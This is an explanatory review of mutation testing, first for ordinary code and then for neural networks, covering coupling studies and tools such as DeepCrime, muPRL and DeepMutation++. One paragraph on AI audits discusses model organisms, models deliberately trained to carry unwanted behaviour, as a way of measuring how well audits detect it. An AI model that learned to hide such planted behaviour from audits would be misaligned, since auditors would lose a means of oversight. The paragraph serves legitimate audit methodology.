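# Mutation testing of deep learning systems and the realism of neural network mutants

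## How mutation testing works and what changes when the program is a neural network

Mutation testing is a method for judging how good a test suite, the collection of tests that accompanies a program, is at catching faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each and runs the tests on all of them. If the tests pass on a faulty copy, they have missed the fault. The idea dates from the 1970s. Since 2018 researchers have also applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples and only indirectly from human-written code.

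Planted faults are useful only if they are related to the faults people make by accident. There is a good deal of evidence on this for ordinary software, and it supports some uses of planted faults much more than others.

### Mutants, killing and the mutation score

The teaching notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```java
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b)
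        return a;
    return b;
}
```

A mutation operator is a rule for planting one kind of fault, such as "replace one comparison sign with another". A tool that applies this rule to `min` can turn `a < b` into `a > b`, and the altered program is called a mutant. Suppose the only test calls `min(1, 2)` and expects 1. The mutant returns 2, so the test fails, which is called killing the mutant.

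Another common operator deletes statements. Without the `if` and its `return a`, the function always returns `b`, so the same test kills this mutant too. A test that called `min(2, 1)` would not kill it, because `b` is the right answer for that input.

Changing `a < b` to `a <= b`, by contrast, creates a mutant that no test can kill. The two versions take different branches only when the numbers are equal, and then both return the same value. This is called an equivalent mutant because it behaves exactly like the original on every possible input, even though its text differs. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), which has language models write the mutants, counts equivalent ones as failed attempts to create a fault.

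The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test set kills. Here `min(1, 2)` scores two out of three and `min(2, 1)` scores one out of three, which is a sensible ranking. But no test can score three out of three, and in a large program it is not obvious how many of the surviving mutants are equivalent. A single score is therefore hard to interpret, and it is much safer to compare two test suites on the same mutants.

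### The two hypotheses

Few real bugs consist of a single flipped comparison operator. The argument for using such crude faults anyway comes from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) and has two parts.

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers usually write code that is correct or nearly correct. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues write in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that if a competent programmer who understands the task gets the program wrong, the program is still "close" to a right one. The second is the coupling effect. DeMillo and colleagues observed that tests that uncover simple errors are often effective at uncovering much more complex ones.

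Mutants can stand in for real faults only if two assumptions hold. The competent programmer hypothesis is that the mistakes people make are similar to small changes to a correct program. The coupling effect is that tests that detect these small changes also detect real mistakes larger than a single mutation.

Ahmed, Schwass and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on the Competent Programmer Hypothesis*, tested how close buggy programs are to correct ones. They took 835 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real faults in open-source Java projects, and tried to recreate each one by chaining mutations together. They recreated 7% of the bugs fully and 71% partly, and failed on the other 22%. The chains that fully recreated a bug were short. They conclude that the hypothesis seems to be true, but that the usual mutation operators leave out important kinds of change. Even if the hypothesis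 is true, a mutant is rarely a real bug, so the case for mutation testing depends almost entirely on the coupling effect.

### Coupling in ordinary software

An early test by Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But the real faults in that study all came from one C program of about 6,000 lines, and a later replication on the same program with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation.

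Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, worked on a much larger scale, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they reconstructed what happens when a developer discovers a bug and writes a test for it. This gave them pairs of test suites that differed only in the test that exposes the bug. If the coupling effect holds, the suite with the extra test should also kill more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults.

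Almost any test that runs previously untested code will kill a few more mutants, so the extra test might raise the mutation score only by adding coverage. To check this, Just and colleagues looked separately at the 258 pairs in which the new test reached no new statements. The mutation score still rose in 59% of them, compared with 94% of the pairs in which the new test did reach new code. Added coverage therefore does not fully explain the rise, although a test that reached no new code killed only about two extra mutants on average.

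They also examined the 95 faults that had no coupled mutant and found that better or additional operators could have covered 32 of them. They could think of no suitable operator for the other 63, or 17% of all the faults, most often because the programmer had written the wrong algorithm, which a small edit to the correct one cannot produce.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,502 bugs at Google, in C++, Java, Python and Go, that developers had marked as high priority. The study asked whether mutation testing on the buggy code would have produced a surviving mutant that the test written for the eventual fix kills. It would have for 1,043 of the bugs (70%). The researchers inspected 50 of the uncoupled bugs, those without such a mutant, by hand. Again, some had no conceivable mutation operator. There were 23 of these, and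 they included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in higher-level specifications.

Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022), in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults*, repeated the experiment on a newer version of Defects4J, using 337 faults from 15 projects, 2,828 test suites and two mutation tools. They found at least one coupled mutant for 80.7% of the faults.

Three studies found that between 70% and 81% of faults were coupled to at least one mutant. This is a solid finding, but a fault counts as coupled even if only one mutant, possibly out of hundreds, is coupled to it. Laurent and colleagues also measured the share of mutants that were coupled to the fault, and found it was below 4% for every operator they used.

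The mutation score has a similar weakness. Just and colleagues had found that suites with higher scores were better at detecting real faults, even after controlling for code coverage, but they did not control for the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) did so in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. Across test suites of all sizes, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection mostly lay between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, it dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Much of the overall correlation therefore arises because larger suites both kill more mutants and detect more faults.

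However, test suites with mutation scores in the top tenth found more real bugs than random suites of the same size, with an average improvement of 11% on the Java faults and 46% on the C faults. Papadakis and colleagues conclude that mutants are good for guiding testers but rather unreliable as replacements for real faults in experiments.

### Looking like a bug and behaving like one

One response to complaints about unrealistic mutants has been to make them look more like real bugs, for instance by training a model on past bug fixes. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, checked whether looks matter. They measured likeness of form with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many short runs of symbols two texts share. For behaviour they used the Ochiai coefficient. If *A* is the set of tests that fail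 on the mutant and *B* the set that fail on the real fault, it is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / √(|*A*| × |*B*|),

which equals 1 when exactly the same tests fail on both and 0 when no test fails on both.

A study of 592 real Java faults and four mutation tools found almost no relation between how much a mutant looked like the real fault and how much it behaved like it. The average behavioural similarity was 0.42 for the mutants that looked most like the fault, 0.40 for those that looked least like it, and 0.41 for randomly picked ones.

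For example, a correct method checks whether a variable is empty before using it, and the buggy version leaves out the check. A crude mutation tool keeps the check but replaces its condition with `true`, so the method always goes ahead. This mutant does exactly the same thing as the buggy version, even though their texts are quite different, with a BLEU score of 0.48.

DeepMutation (unrelated to the neural network framework of the same name described below), which learned from some 787,000 bug-fixing commits, did worst. It produced at least one mutant that perfectly matched the real fault's behaviour for only 9.76% of the faults, against 61% to 76% for the other three tools. Part of that gap arises because it produces fewer mutants, but when Ojdanic and colleagues limited the other tools to the same number, those tools still matched 42% to 45% of the faults. Knowledge of real bugs can still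 help, since the best of the four tools, IBIR, plants faults by reversing patterns from real bug fixes. But textual resemblance to real bugs fails as a measure of realism, so more recent work such as *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) judges how close its mutants come to real bugs by which tests detect them.

### Mutants as goals and mutants as substitutes

People use mutants for two jobs, and Ojdanic and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses them.

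Google uses mutants as goals for writing tests. When a developer submits a change for review, the system shows a few mutants that the existing tests fail to kill, never more than seven per file, and the developer can respond by writing a test. Petrović and colleagues found that developers wrote more test code for files that had gone through this process more often, and that fewer new mutants survived in those files. Projects chose to take part, so this was not a randomised experiment. For this use, a mutant's resemblance to a bug matters little as long as the mutant prompts a good test.

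The other use of mutants is to substitute for real faults. Researchers comparing two testing methods rarely have enough real bugs to tell which method finds more, so they count how many mutants each one kills. In this use, a mutant that behaves unlike a real bug leads to a wrong answer.

Ojdanic and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of five tests, two of which, t0 and t1, expose the real fault.

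| Tests that kill the mutant | Ochiai similarity to the fault | Share of those tests that also expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| t0, t1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| t0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| t0, t1, t2 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The mutant that only t0 kills is a perfect goal for writing tests, since any test that kills it also finds the bug. But it is a worse substitute for the bug than the mutant in the bottom row is. Of the ten possible suites of two tests, three find the bug without killing the t0 mutant, while only two kill the bottom mutant without finding the bug.

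The same split appeared in the real data. Among mutants for which more than 80% of the killing tests also exposed the fault, only 23% had an Ochiai similarity to that fault above 0.8. A set of mutants can therefore be excellent for improving tests but mediocre for measuring how good they are, and realism matters most when measuring tests.

### Where a neural network can go wrong

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. A developer collects training data and writes a training program, which defines the layers and controls how training runs. Training then adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on the data. In a network that reads handwritten digits, no line of code describes what a 7 looks like, so a mutation tool has no comparison such as `a < b` to reverse there.

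Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, identified three places where a fault can go instead:

- the training data, for example by giving some images the wrong label or deleting part of the set;
- the training program, for example by leaving out a layer;
- the trained network itself, by altering its weights, neurons or layers directly.

Pre-training mutation puts a fault in the training data or the training program, and the fault takes effect only when the network is trained again. "Pre-training" here means "before training", not the first stage of training a language model. Post-training mutation changes a network that has already been trained, which takes far less computation because it skips the retraining. Ordinary mutation tools do not help much even with the training program, which is normal code. Ma and colleagues point out that a slight change often crashes the program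 or spoils the training so visibly that nobody would need a test to notice.

Training also involves chance. The program typically starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, and the result is sensitive to their order. Two runs on the same data therefore give different networks, which agree on most inputs and disagree on some. One wrong answer from `min` proves that something is broken, but an input that the original network gets right and the mutant gets wrong may be due to chance in the two training runs. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) therefore train every version several times and use a killing probability, the share of repeated trainings in which the original gets an input right and the mutant gets it wrong.

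The two hypotheses of 1978 may not hold for neural networks. A small edit to a training program can change the network's behavior substantially. Ahmed and colleagues note that real faults in deep learning projects often combine several mistakes in data preparation, layer design and training settings, whereas a typical mutant contains one. Ma and colleagues designed their operators to measure the quality of test data and said they were not trying to simulate human errors. Other researchers have since used network mutants to evaluate methods for locating faults, repairing programs and cleaning data, and for those purposes the mutants do have to behave like real faults.

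The same problem affects audits, which are investigations meant to find hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. The only way to learn how often an audit succeeds is to run it on models with known faults, so researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an unwanted behaviour. An audit's success rate on model organisms applies to other models only to the extent that the planted behaviour resembles unwanted behaviour that arises by accident.

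## Making mutants before training, through data, architecture and training settings

Pre-training mutation can imitate real mistakes at the stage where people make them. How realistic the mutants are depends on which faults a tool introduces, and the faults in the first such tool were based on educated guesses.

### DeepMutation's eight operators

Ma and colleagues proposed eight operators that apply before training. Five alter the data and three alter the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the training program defines.

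| Operator | What it does | Mistake it mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Data repetition | Duplicates some training items | Collecting the same item twice from overlapping sources |
| Label error | Gives some items a wrong label | Mislabelling in a large dataset |
| Data missing | Removes some items | Deleting data by accident |
| Data shuffle | Changes the order of the items | Overlooking that order affects training |
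| Noise perturbation | Adds random noise, for instance to pixels | Using camera images spoilt by rain, snow or dust |
| Layer removal | Deletes a layer | Deleting the line of code that defines it |
| Layer addition | Adds a layer | Adding or duplicating such a line |
| Activation function removal | Removes a layer's activation functions | Forgetting to include them |

An activation function is a non-linear step applied to a neuron's output, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without these steps, a stack of layers can do no more than a single linear layer.

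The data operators can act on the whole training set or on one class, such as the images of the digit 7. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues altered 1% of the data, which is 600 images for MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 handwritten digits for training. They also kept the architectural changes mild. Layer removal applies only to layers whose input and output have the same shape, so that the remaining layers still fit together, and it mainly targets layers whose removal makes little difference. They discarded any mutant that got wrong more than 20% of the test inputs that the original network got right.

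The same settings damaged some networks much more than others. On two digit classifiers, the mutants got between 0.13% and 2.43% of those inputs wrong on average, depending on the network and the test data. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of things like cats and airplanes, the range was 2.99% to 17.20%. Some of that damage is probably due to chance, because the original classifier was only 78% accurate, and retraining a mediocre network changes many of its answers even if nobody plants a fault.

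Each operator in the table represents a plausible mistake. Ma and colleagues did not check how often developers make these mistakes, but they had little need to because they wanted to evaluate test data, not simulate human faults.

### Ordinary mutation tools on training code

Existing Python mutation tools have little to alter in a typical training program, although running one would be simpler, even with the crashes and spoilt training that Ma and colleagues warned of. A typical training script is a plain sequence of calls to a framework, the library that supplies the layers and the training procedure, so it has few comparisons or loops.

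In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues used mutmut, a general-purpose mutation tool, to plant faults in a network that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. They mutated three versions of the application, built on Theano, TensorFlow and Keras, and the code of the frameworks themselves. Mutmut's eight operators make standard changes, such as swapping `+` and `-`, removing a `not` or adding 1 to a number, and produced 1,832 buggy versions.

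Of these, 727 (40%) crashed, four hung and 1,101 (60%) trained a network and reported its accuracy without any error message. Ma and colleagues were right to expect many crashes, but they also expected visibly bad training, and most of the versions that ran were about as accurate as the clean ones. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant for Theano or TensorFlow, nor for Keras once Jia and colleagues had excluded five versions with impossible results. One of those had a reported accuracy of 884,543 because the mutation had changed a division to a multiplication in the line that calculates accuracy.

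A conventional mutant of training code is therefore likely either to crash or to do very little. Some of the mutants that do little are equivalent mutants. For example, one mutation sent the program down the wrong branch of an `if` statement, but both branches ran the same calculation under the settings in use. One exception changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The TensorFlow version set it to 0.001, and adding 1 made it 1.001, which badly damaged the network's accuracy. A developer is unlikely to type 1.001 by accident, but could easily type 0.01.

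This evidence is limited because Jia and colleagues ran each buggy version only once, and all of them came from a single application. Training also executed only 147 to 287 lines of application code, compared with 4,806 to 80,524 lines of framework code, so the results are probably a better guide to bugs in frameworks than to bugs in training scripts. Still, later work has mostly followed the approach of Ma and colleagues, and *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) concludes from that later work that specialised operators can be more informative than conventional ones.

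Jia and colleagues also noticed a problem with basing realistic faults on collections of real bugs, which contain only the bugs that somebody found. If many coding errors leave accuracy almost unchanged, few of them will reach such a collection, and operators based on it will miss them too.

### What developers get wrong

The best-known collection of real deep learning faults comes from Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They manually examined 477 Stack Overflow discussions and 582 bug reports, proposed changes and code revisions from GitHub. Only 149 of these 1,059 artefacts described an identifiable fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 10 researchers and 10 practitioners added another 226 fault descriptions. The taxonomy sorts the resulting 375 cases into 92 types under five headings: the model, its inputs, training,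 the use of graphics processors and the use of the framework's functions.

Of the 92 fault types, 27 came only from the interviews. The most common fault online was an array of numbers with the wrong shape, with 21 cases. Bad data rarely came up online, presumably because Stack Overflow users cannot repair someone else's dataset. Wrong labels came up once online and 12 times in the interviews, and a shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online.

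To check the result, Humbatova and colleagues surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories of fault. Problems with training data were the most common; 95% of respondents had encountered them, and 61% of those called them critical. Only 24% had encountered a missing, redundant or wrong layer, the least common category.

They also compared DeepMutation's eight operators with the taxonomy. All but data shuffle match a real type of fault, but the seven that match cover just 6 of the 92 types. The two that add and remove layers both imitate the category that the fewest developers had encountered. Operators shouldn't be expected to cover every type, since some faults make poor mutants, but there was plenty of room for new ones.

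### From fault reports to DeepCrime

DeepCrime is a mutation tool for Keras networks, and its operators come from records of real faults. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived 35 operators from three studies: 27 from the taxonomy, five from a collection of bug reports about five frameworks, and three from a set of reproducible bugs in programs that use TensorFlow.

Two of the authors acted as assessors. They divided the taxonomy's 149 online cases between them, wrote a short description of each usable fault and proposed an operator that would imitate it. Both assessed the 49 interview tags, which were short labels for the faults people had described, and they initially agreed on 42. In five cases, only one assessor saw a possible operator. In the other two, their proposals differed slightly, as with "delete layer" and "delete dropout layer". They settled all seven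 in a meeting. The initial agreement of 86% is respectable, but all three authors had also worked on the taxonomy, so nobody from outside checked how they derived operators from faults.

The assessors left out every fault that inevitably crashes the program, because any test kills a mutant that crashes, so such a mutant can't be used to tell good tests from bad ones. This makes sense for measuring tests, but it removes much of what developers struggle with. The most common fault online was an array of the wrong shape, which usually stops the program, although one interviewee had loaded image data with its dimensions in the wrong order and was surprised that the program ran. DeepCrime's operators therefore represent only the real faults that still leave a working network.

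Humbatova and colleagues built 24 of the 35 operators, in eight groups.

| Group | Operators built | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | Give a percentage of the items in one class a different, randomly chosen label |
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) | 4 | Lower the learning rate, so that each step changes the weights too little |
| Activation function | 3 | Make a layer linear by removing its activation function |
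| Regularisation (measures against memorising the training data) | 5 | Remove a layer's penalty on large weights |
| Weights | 3 | Change the rule for setting a layer's starting weights |
| Loss function | 1 | Replace the measure of error that training reduces |
| Optimisation function | 2 | Replace the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights |
| Validation | 1 | Remove the held-out data used to monitor training |

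Some of these are subtler than anything in DeepMutation. One data operator copies items from one large class and labels the copies as another large class. The network is then trained on the same item under two different labels, as might happen if the people labelling the data disagreed about the boundary between the two classes.

Ten of the 11 unbuilt operators change layers, for example by adding or removing a layer or changing its type or number of neurons. The eleventh removes data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its items. Each layer expects input of a particular shape, so a change to one layer can force changes in others, and some of the mutants would crash. Leaving out the layer operators matters more than the survey figure for missing and wrong layers suggests, because faults in a layer's properties, such as its number of neurons, form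 a separate category in the survey, and 76% of the respondents had met those.

DeepCrime makes only one change per mutant. It can change the activation function or the loss function but not both at once, as *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) notes. In principle, a user could create a compound fault by applying the tool repeatedly.

### One operator from script to retrained mutant

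The operator that removes training data shows how the tool works. In simplified form, the script for a digit classifier might contain these two lines:

```python
model.compile(loss="categorical_crossentropy", optimizer="adam")
model.fit(x_train, y_train, epochs=12)
```

The `compile` call sets the loss function and the optimisation procedure. The `fit` call trains the model, here for 12 epochs (passes through the data).

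DeepCrime first parses the script into a syntax tree, a structure in which every call and every argument is a separate node. It searches the tree for the `fit` call, whose arguments reveal that the images are in `x_train` and the labels in `y_train`. It then inserts a call to one of its own functions and converts the tree back into Python. With the percentage set to 50, the mutated script would look roughly like this:

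```python
model.compile(loss="categorical_crossentropy", optimizer="adam")
x_train, y_train = remove_data(x_train, y_train, percentage=50)
model.fit(x_train, y_train, epochs=12)
```

The inserted function deletes the same proportion of every class, so on MNIST the mutant would train on about 30,000 digits with the usual class balance. Other operators need smaller code changes, such as overwriting the 12 to change the number of epochs. An operator that alters a layer has to act earlier, just before `compile`, because the layers must be final by then.

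By default, DeepCrime runs the mutated script and the original 20 times each, then compares the accuracy of the two groups of networks with a statistical test. Users can choose the percentage or let the tool search for one that makes the mutant detectable but not trivial. The script only has to evaluate the network inside a function called `main()` and return the score from that function.

### Reinforcement learning

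Reinforcement learning has no fixed training set for a data operator to damage. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated car park, and receives numerical rewards. Training makes the actions that lead to high rewards more likely. Developers can therefore make mistakes that don't arise in image classification, for example by defining the reward incorrectly or making the agent experiment too much or too little.

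Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, drew the operators for their tool, RLMutation, from existing fault taxonomies and earlier mutation tools. Some operators corrupt what the agent observes, as a broken sensor would. Others imitate errors in writing the learning algorithm, such as leaving out the final state of an episode, and a third group alters the network that chooses the agent's actions. Tambon and colleagues also combined operators into higher-order mutants, which contain more than one fault, whereas DeepCrime makes single changes.

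In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) derived mutation operators again from the beginning. They analysed 2,787 items from GitHub and question-and-answer sites, and extended an earlier taxonomy to 48 types of fault. They were interested in developers who use ready-made learning algorithms, so they left out mistakes made only when writing an algorithm from scratch. Two of them proposed 15 operators, two others checked the list without changing it, and the team built eight.

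The labellers found it hard to sort the posts consistently. Before discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.546, where 1 is perfect agreement and values below about 0.667 are usually considered unreliable. It rose to 0.926 after they met to resolve their differences, but another team might well have reached a different consensus.

The eight operators that muPRL implements mostly introduce badly chosen settings. For example, one changes the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones, and another cuts training short. The seven unimplemented operators need custom code for each environment or do not apply everywhere. One of them would make rewards sparse, so that the agent learns how well it did only at the end of an episode, but this requires knowing how the environment calculates its rewards. Of the three operators for reward faults, muPRL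 implements only the one for the discount factor, so it barely covers badly designed rewards, which are arguably the fault most typical of reinforcement learning.

Thomas and colleagues then compared muPRL with RLMutation. Each test is a starting situation, such as the position and speed of a cart that has to balance a pole. They assembled an easy set of tests and a hard one, and measured sensitivity, the relative fall in the mutation score when the easy set replaces the hard one. For muPRL, the average sensitivity was 0.11 or 0.18 on the cart task, depending on the learning algorithm, but between 0.50 and 1.00 on three more difficult tasks. For RLMutation, it never exceeded 0.04 in the four combinations of task and algorithm that they could compare, because the easy tests already killed between 83% and 100% of the mutants and the hard tests could kill few more.

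The comparison may favor muPRL, because Thomas and colleagues chose the hard situations using networks trained to predict where muPRL's own mutants fail. Even if the gap is real, it measures how well the mutants separate good tests from bad ones, not whether they behave like real faults.

### Whether changing the data counts as mutation

In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) doubt that many of these operators are mutation operators. Their first premise is that mutation testing changes the program but not the tests.

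The second premise is an analogy with test-driven development, in which the tests exist before the program and the programmer revises the program until enough of them pass. Panichella and Liem think training has the same structure. The training data are the tests, with each label giving the right answer for one input. The training algorithm is the programmer, because it adjusts the model until enough of its answers are right, and the trained model is the program.

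If the analogy between training data and tests holds, an operator that falsifies labels changes the tests rather than the program, and the resulting network correctly implements a bad specification. Panichella and Liem prefer to call this test amplification, and they say the same of every operator that acts on data. They consider changes to the architecture ambiguous, because the training script can be seen either as the program or as a specification from which training produces the real program. Only post-training mutation clearly alters the program, but some of those mutants are unrealistic because no training algorithm would duplicate a layer between one step and the next.

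The argument about data is not very convincing. Mutation testing of a network evaluates a separate test set that the network never sees during training, not the training data. Panichella and Liem describe this test set themselves, and an operator that changes training labels does not change it. The training data are part of what produces the program under test, which is how Ma and colleagues treated them.

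Panichella and Liem's doubts about the two hypotheses behind mutation testing are much harder to dismiss. The competent programmer hypothesis assumes that a faulty program is close to a correct one, but it is unclear what a correct network would be. Developers do not want perfect accuracy on the training data, since it suggests that the network has memorised them, and even a perfect test score would not prove that the network does what people intended. The coupling effect assumes that one can tell simple faults from complex ones. But retraining alone can change a network noticeably, while adding noise to a few pixels may have no effect. Panichella and Liem therefore want researchers to work out what counts as a small mutant, state which part of the system they are testing, and ask experts what realistic faults look like.

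A practical reply to the complaint about data is that developers do make the mistakes these operators imitate, whatever the operators are called. Interviewees described wrong labels as a common annoyance, and nearly everyone in the taxonomy's survey had struggled with training data. Developers whose network has learned from bad labels need a test set that exposes the problem, and it hardly matters to them whether the program or the specification was at fault.

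I think that reply works, but only for kinds of mistake.

The taxonomy shows that people mislabel data, but not whether the planted errors resemble the ones people make. DeepCrime replaces a label with a random one, whereas human labellers presumably confuse things that look alike. The taxonomy also lists types of fault without typical amounts, so we can't tell from it whether mislabelling 1% or 30% of the data would be realistic.

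Such operators may be unable to reproduce some of the most harmful data faults. Panichella and Liem give the example of a biased dataset, which can lead to discriminatory decisions even though nobody could identify the bias from any single item. DeepCrime's closest operator removes items from classes that are already rare. That would not reproduce a dataset in which every class is well represented but one group of people is missing from all of them.

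Mutations that imitate real mistakes can also have no measurable effect. Developers do leave out validation data, but when Humbatova and colleagues removed it in the five systems they tried, they could not tell any of the resulting mutants apart from the originals.

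## Making mutants from a trained network, through weights, neurons and layers

DeepCrime trains each mutant 20 times, which takes a lot of computation. Post-training mutation avoids this by editing a finished network, which takes seconds. Ma and colleagues compare this to mutating a compiled program rather than its source code, which avoids compiling every mutant. However, the edits don't correspond to any obvious human mistake, so it is less clear what the mutants represent.

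### The operators of DeepMutation and DeepMutation++

DeepMutation has eight operators for trained networks. Its successor, DeepMutation++ (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2019), also has eight. It drops the operator that removes activation functions and makes layer duplication a separate operator, whereas DeepMutation treats duplication as a form of layer addition.

A tiny network is enough to show what they do. It has two inputs, a layer of two neurons, A and B, and one output, and it answers "yes" if the output is positive. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up the results, and then an activation function called ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero:

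- A = ReLU(0.6·x₁ − 0.2·x₂)
- B = ReLU(0.1·x₁ + 0.3·x₂)
- output = 0.9·A − 0.6·B

For the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, A is 1.0 and B is 0.5, so the output is 0.60 and the answer is "yes". The table shows each DeepMutation++ operator applied to neuron A or to the whole layer.

| Operator | Effect in the example | New output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing (random noise on weights) | A's first weight drops from 0.6 to 0.45, so A = 0.7 | 0.33 | yes |
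| Weight shuffling (reorders a neuron's incoming weights) | A's weights become −0.2 and 0.6, so A = 0.2 | −0.12 | no |
| Neuron effect blocking (sets outgoing weights to zero) | The 0.9 becomes 0 | −0.30 | no |
| Neuron activation inverse (flips the sign of a neuron's sum) | A's sum becomes −1.0, so A = 0 | −0.30 | no |
| Neuron switch (exchanges two neurons in a layer) | The output becomes 0.9·B − 0.6·A | −0.15 | no |
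| Layer removal | The inputs go straight to the output | 1.20 | yes |
| Layer addition (inserts an activation layer) | A second ReLU has nothing left to change | 0.60 | yes |
| Layer duplication | A and B pass through the same layer again and become 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.30 | yes |

Blocking and inverting neuron A have the same effect on this input, but not on every input. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, A's sum is −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. Blocking A then changes nothing, while inverting it changes the sum to 0.2, so A outputs 0.2 instead of 0.

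Removing or duplicating the layer works here only because the layer has as many outputs as inputs. Most networks have few such layers, so the layer operators can be applied in few places.

MuNN, which Shen, Wan and Chen published in the same year as DeepMutation, has five operators. They delete input neurons, delete hidden neurons, change a weight, change an activation function, or change a bias, which is a constant added to the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs.

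DeepMutation++ has nine more operators for recurrent networks, which read a sequence such as a sentence one step at a time and carry a running summary, called the state, from each step to the next. Ahmed and colleagues describe how these operators act on weights, states and gates. The gates control how much of the old state the network keeps and how much new information it lets in. Depending on the operator, the tool adds noise, keeps fewer digits of each number or resets the state partway through the input.

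### How much to change and what to discard

Users of DeepMutation++ control the damage with two main settings. The mutation ratio is the share of weights or neurons that an operator changes, and the layer operators don't use it. To remove mutants that are too badly damaged, the tool keeps a mutant only if its accuracy exceeds the original network's accuracy multiplied by the accuracy threshold. The example command in DeepMutation++'s *Runtime Analysis* uses a ratio of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9. If the original network is 99% accurate, the tool then discards every mutant with an accuracy of 89.1% or less.

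Mutating a trained network at a ratio of 1% is not equivalent to mutating 1% of its training data. When Ma and colleagues used 1% for both on their two digit classifiers, the post-training mutants misclassified between 1.47% and 4.55% of the inputs on average, compared with at most 2.43% for the pre-training mutants. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the post-training range was 7.34% to 11.48%, within the pre-training range.

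Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, point out that the accuracy threshold is hard to set by hand. A poor choice can leave the tool with no mutants, or with only equivalent ones.

### One operator, many different mutants

Most of these operators choose their weights or neurons at random, so applying one twice to the same network gives two different mutants. When Kim and colleagues did this to a digit classifier with the neuron activation inverse operator, the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points.

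They then measured this for every operator on four networks, which recognise digits, identify speakers, estimate where an eye is looking and steer a simulated car. For each operator, they made 20 mutants from one trained network and counted the training inputs that some mutants got right and others got wrong. For gaze and steering, an answer was right if it was close enough to the correct angle. The table gives these disagreement rates, with a dash where the operator did not run.

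| Operator | Digits | Speakers | Eye gaze | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | 0.3% | 8.6% | 70.5% | 33.2% |
| Weight shuffling | 67.1% | 81.2% | 98.0% | 74.6% |
| Neuron effect blocking | 33.1% | 70.2% | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Neuron activation inverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 46.3% |
| Neuron switch | 79.3% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 42.1% |
| Layer removal | 0.0% | – | – | 27.3% |
| Layer addition | 99.9% | – | – | 100.0% |
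| Layer duplication | 0.0% | 5.7% | – | 27.6% |

The layer removal operator could remove only dropout layers, which randomly switch off neurons during training and do nothing afterwards. Its mutants were therefore equivalent to the original, so its result of zero is not a sign of quality.

The very high disagreement rates may overstate the problem, because an input counts even if only one mutant's output differs from the others. If 19 mutants were perfect and one got everything wrong, the rate would be 100%. Kim and colleagues also checked how many mutants it takes to estimate average accuracy reliably, and those results are harder to dismiss. The digit and speaker networks needed relatively few, but for gaze and steering, the estimate had not stabilized after 100 mutants for most of the operators. DeepMutation++ treats each edited network as a separate mutant, so whether a test set kills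 a given mutant can depend heavily on which neurons the tool happened to pick.

### MuFF's inhibitors and stability check

Kim and colleagues suspected that the existing operators were too aggressive. Inverting a neuron is drastic, and blocking it removes its effect entirely. Gaussian fuzzing is gentler, but the DeepMutation++ version has its own problems. It multiplies a weight by 1 + ε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution around zero, so the weight changes sign if ε is below −1. With the standard deviation of 0.5 in the tool's example command, that happens to about 2% of the mutated weights. The tool also clips every mutated weight to the range from −1 to 1, which may make other mutants too mild to detect.

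Their own tool, MuFF, has two new operators that only ever shrink weights:

*w*′ = *w* · (1 − λ)

The inhibition factor λ lies between 0 and 1. Weight Inhibitor applies the formula to randomly chosen weights anywhere in the network, while Neuron Inhibitor shrinks only the outgoing weights of randomly chosen neurons. A separate ratio sets how many weights or neurons the operator affects. Kim and colleagues chose 5% for Weight Inhibitor after trying values up to 100%.

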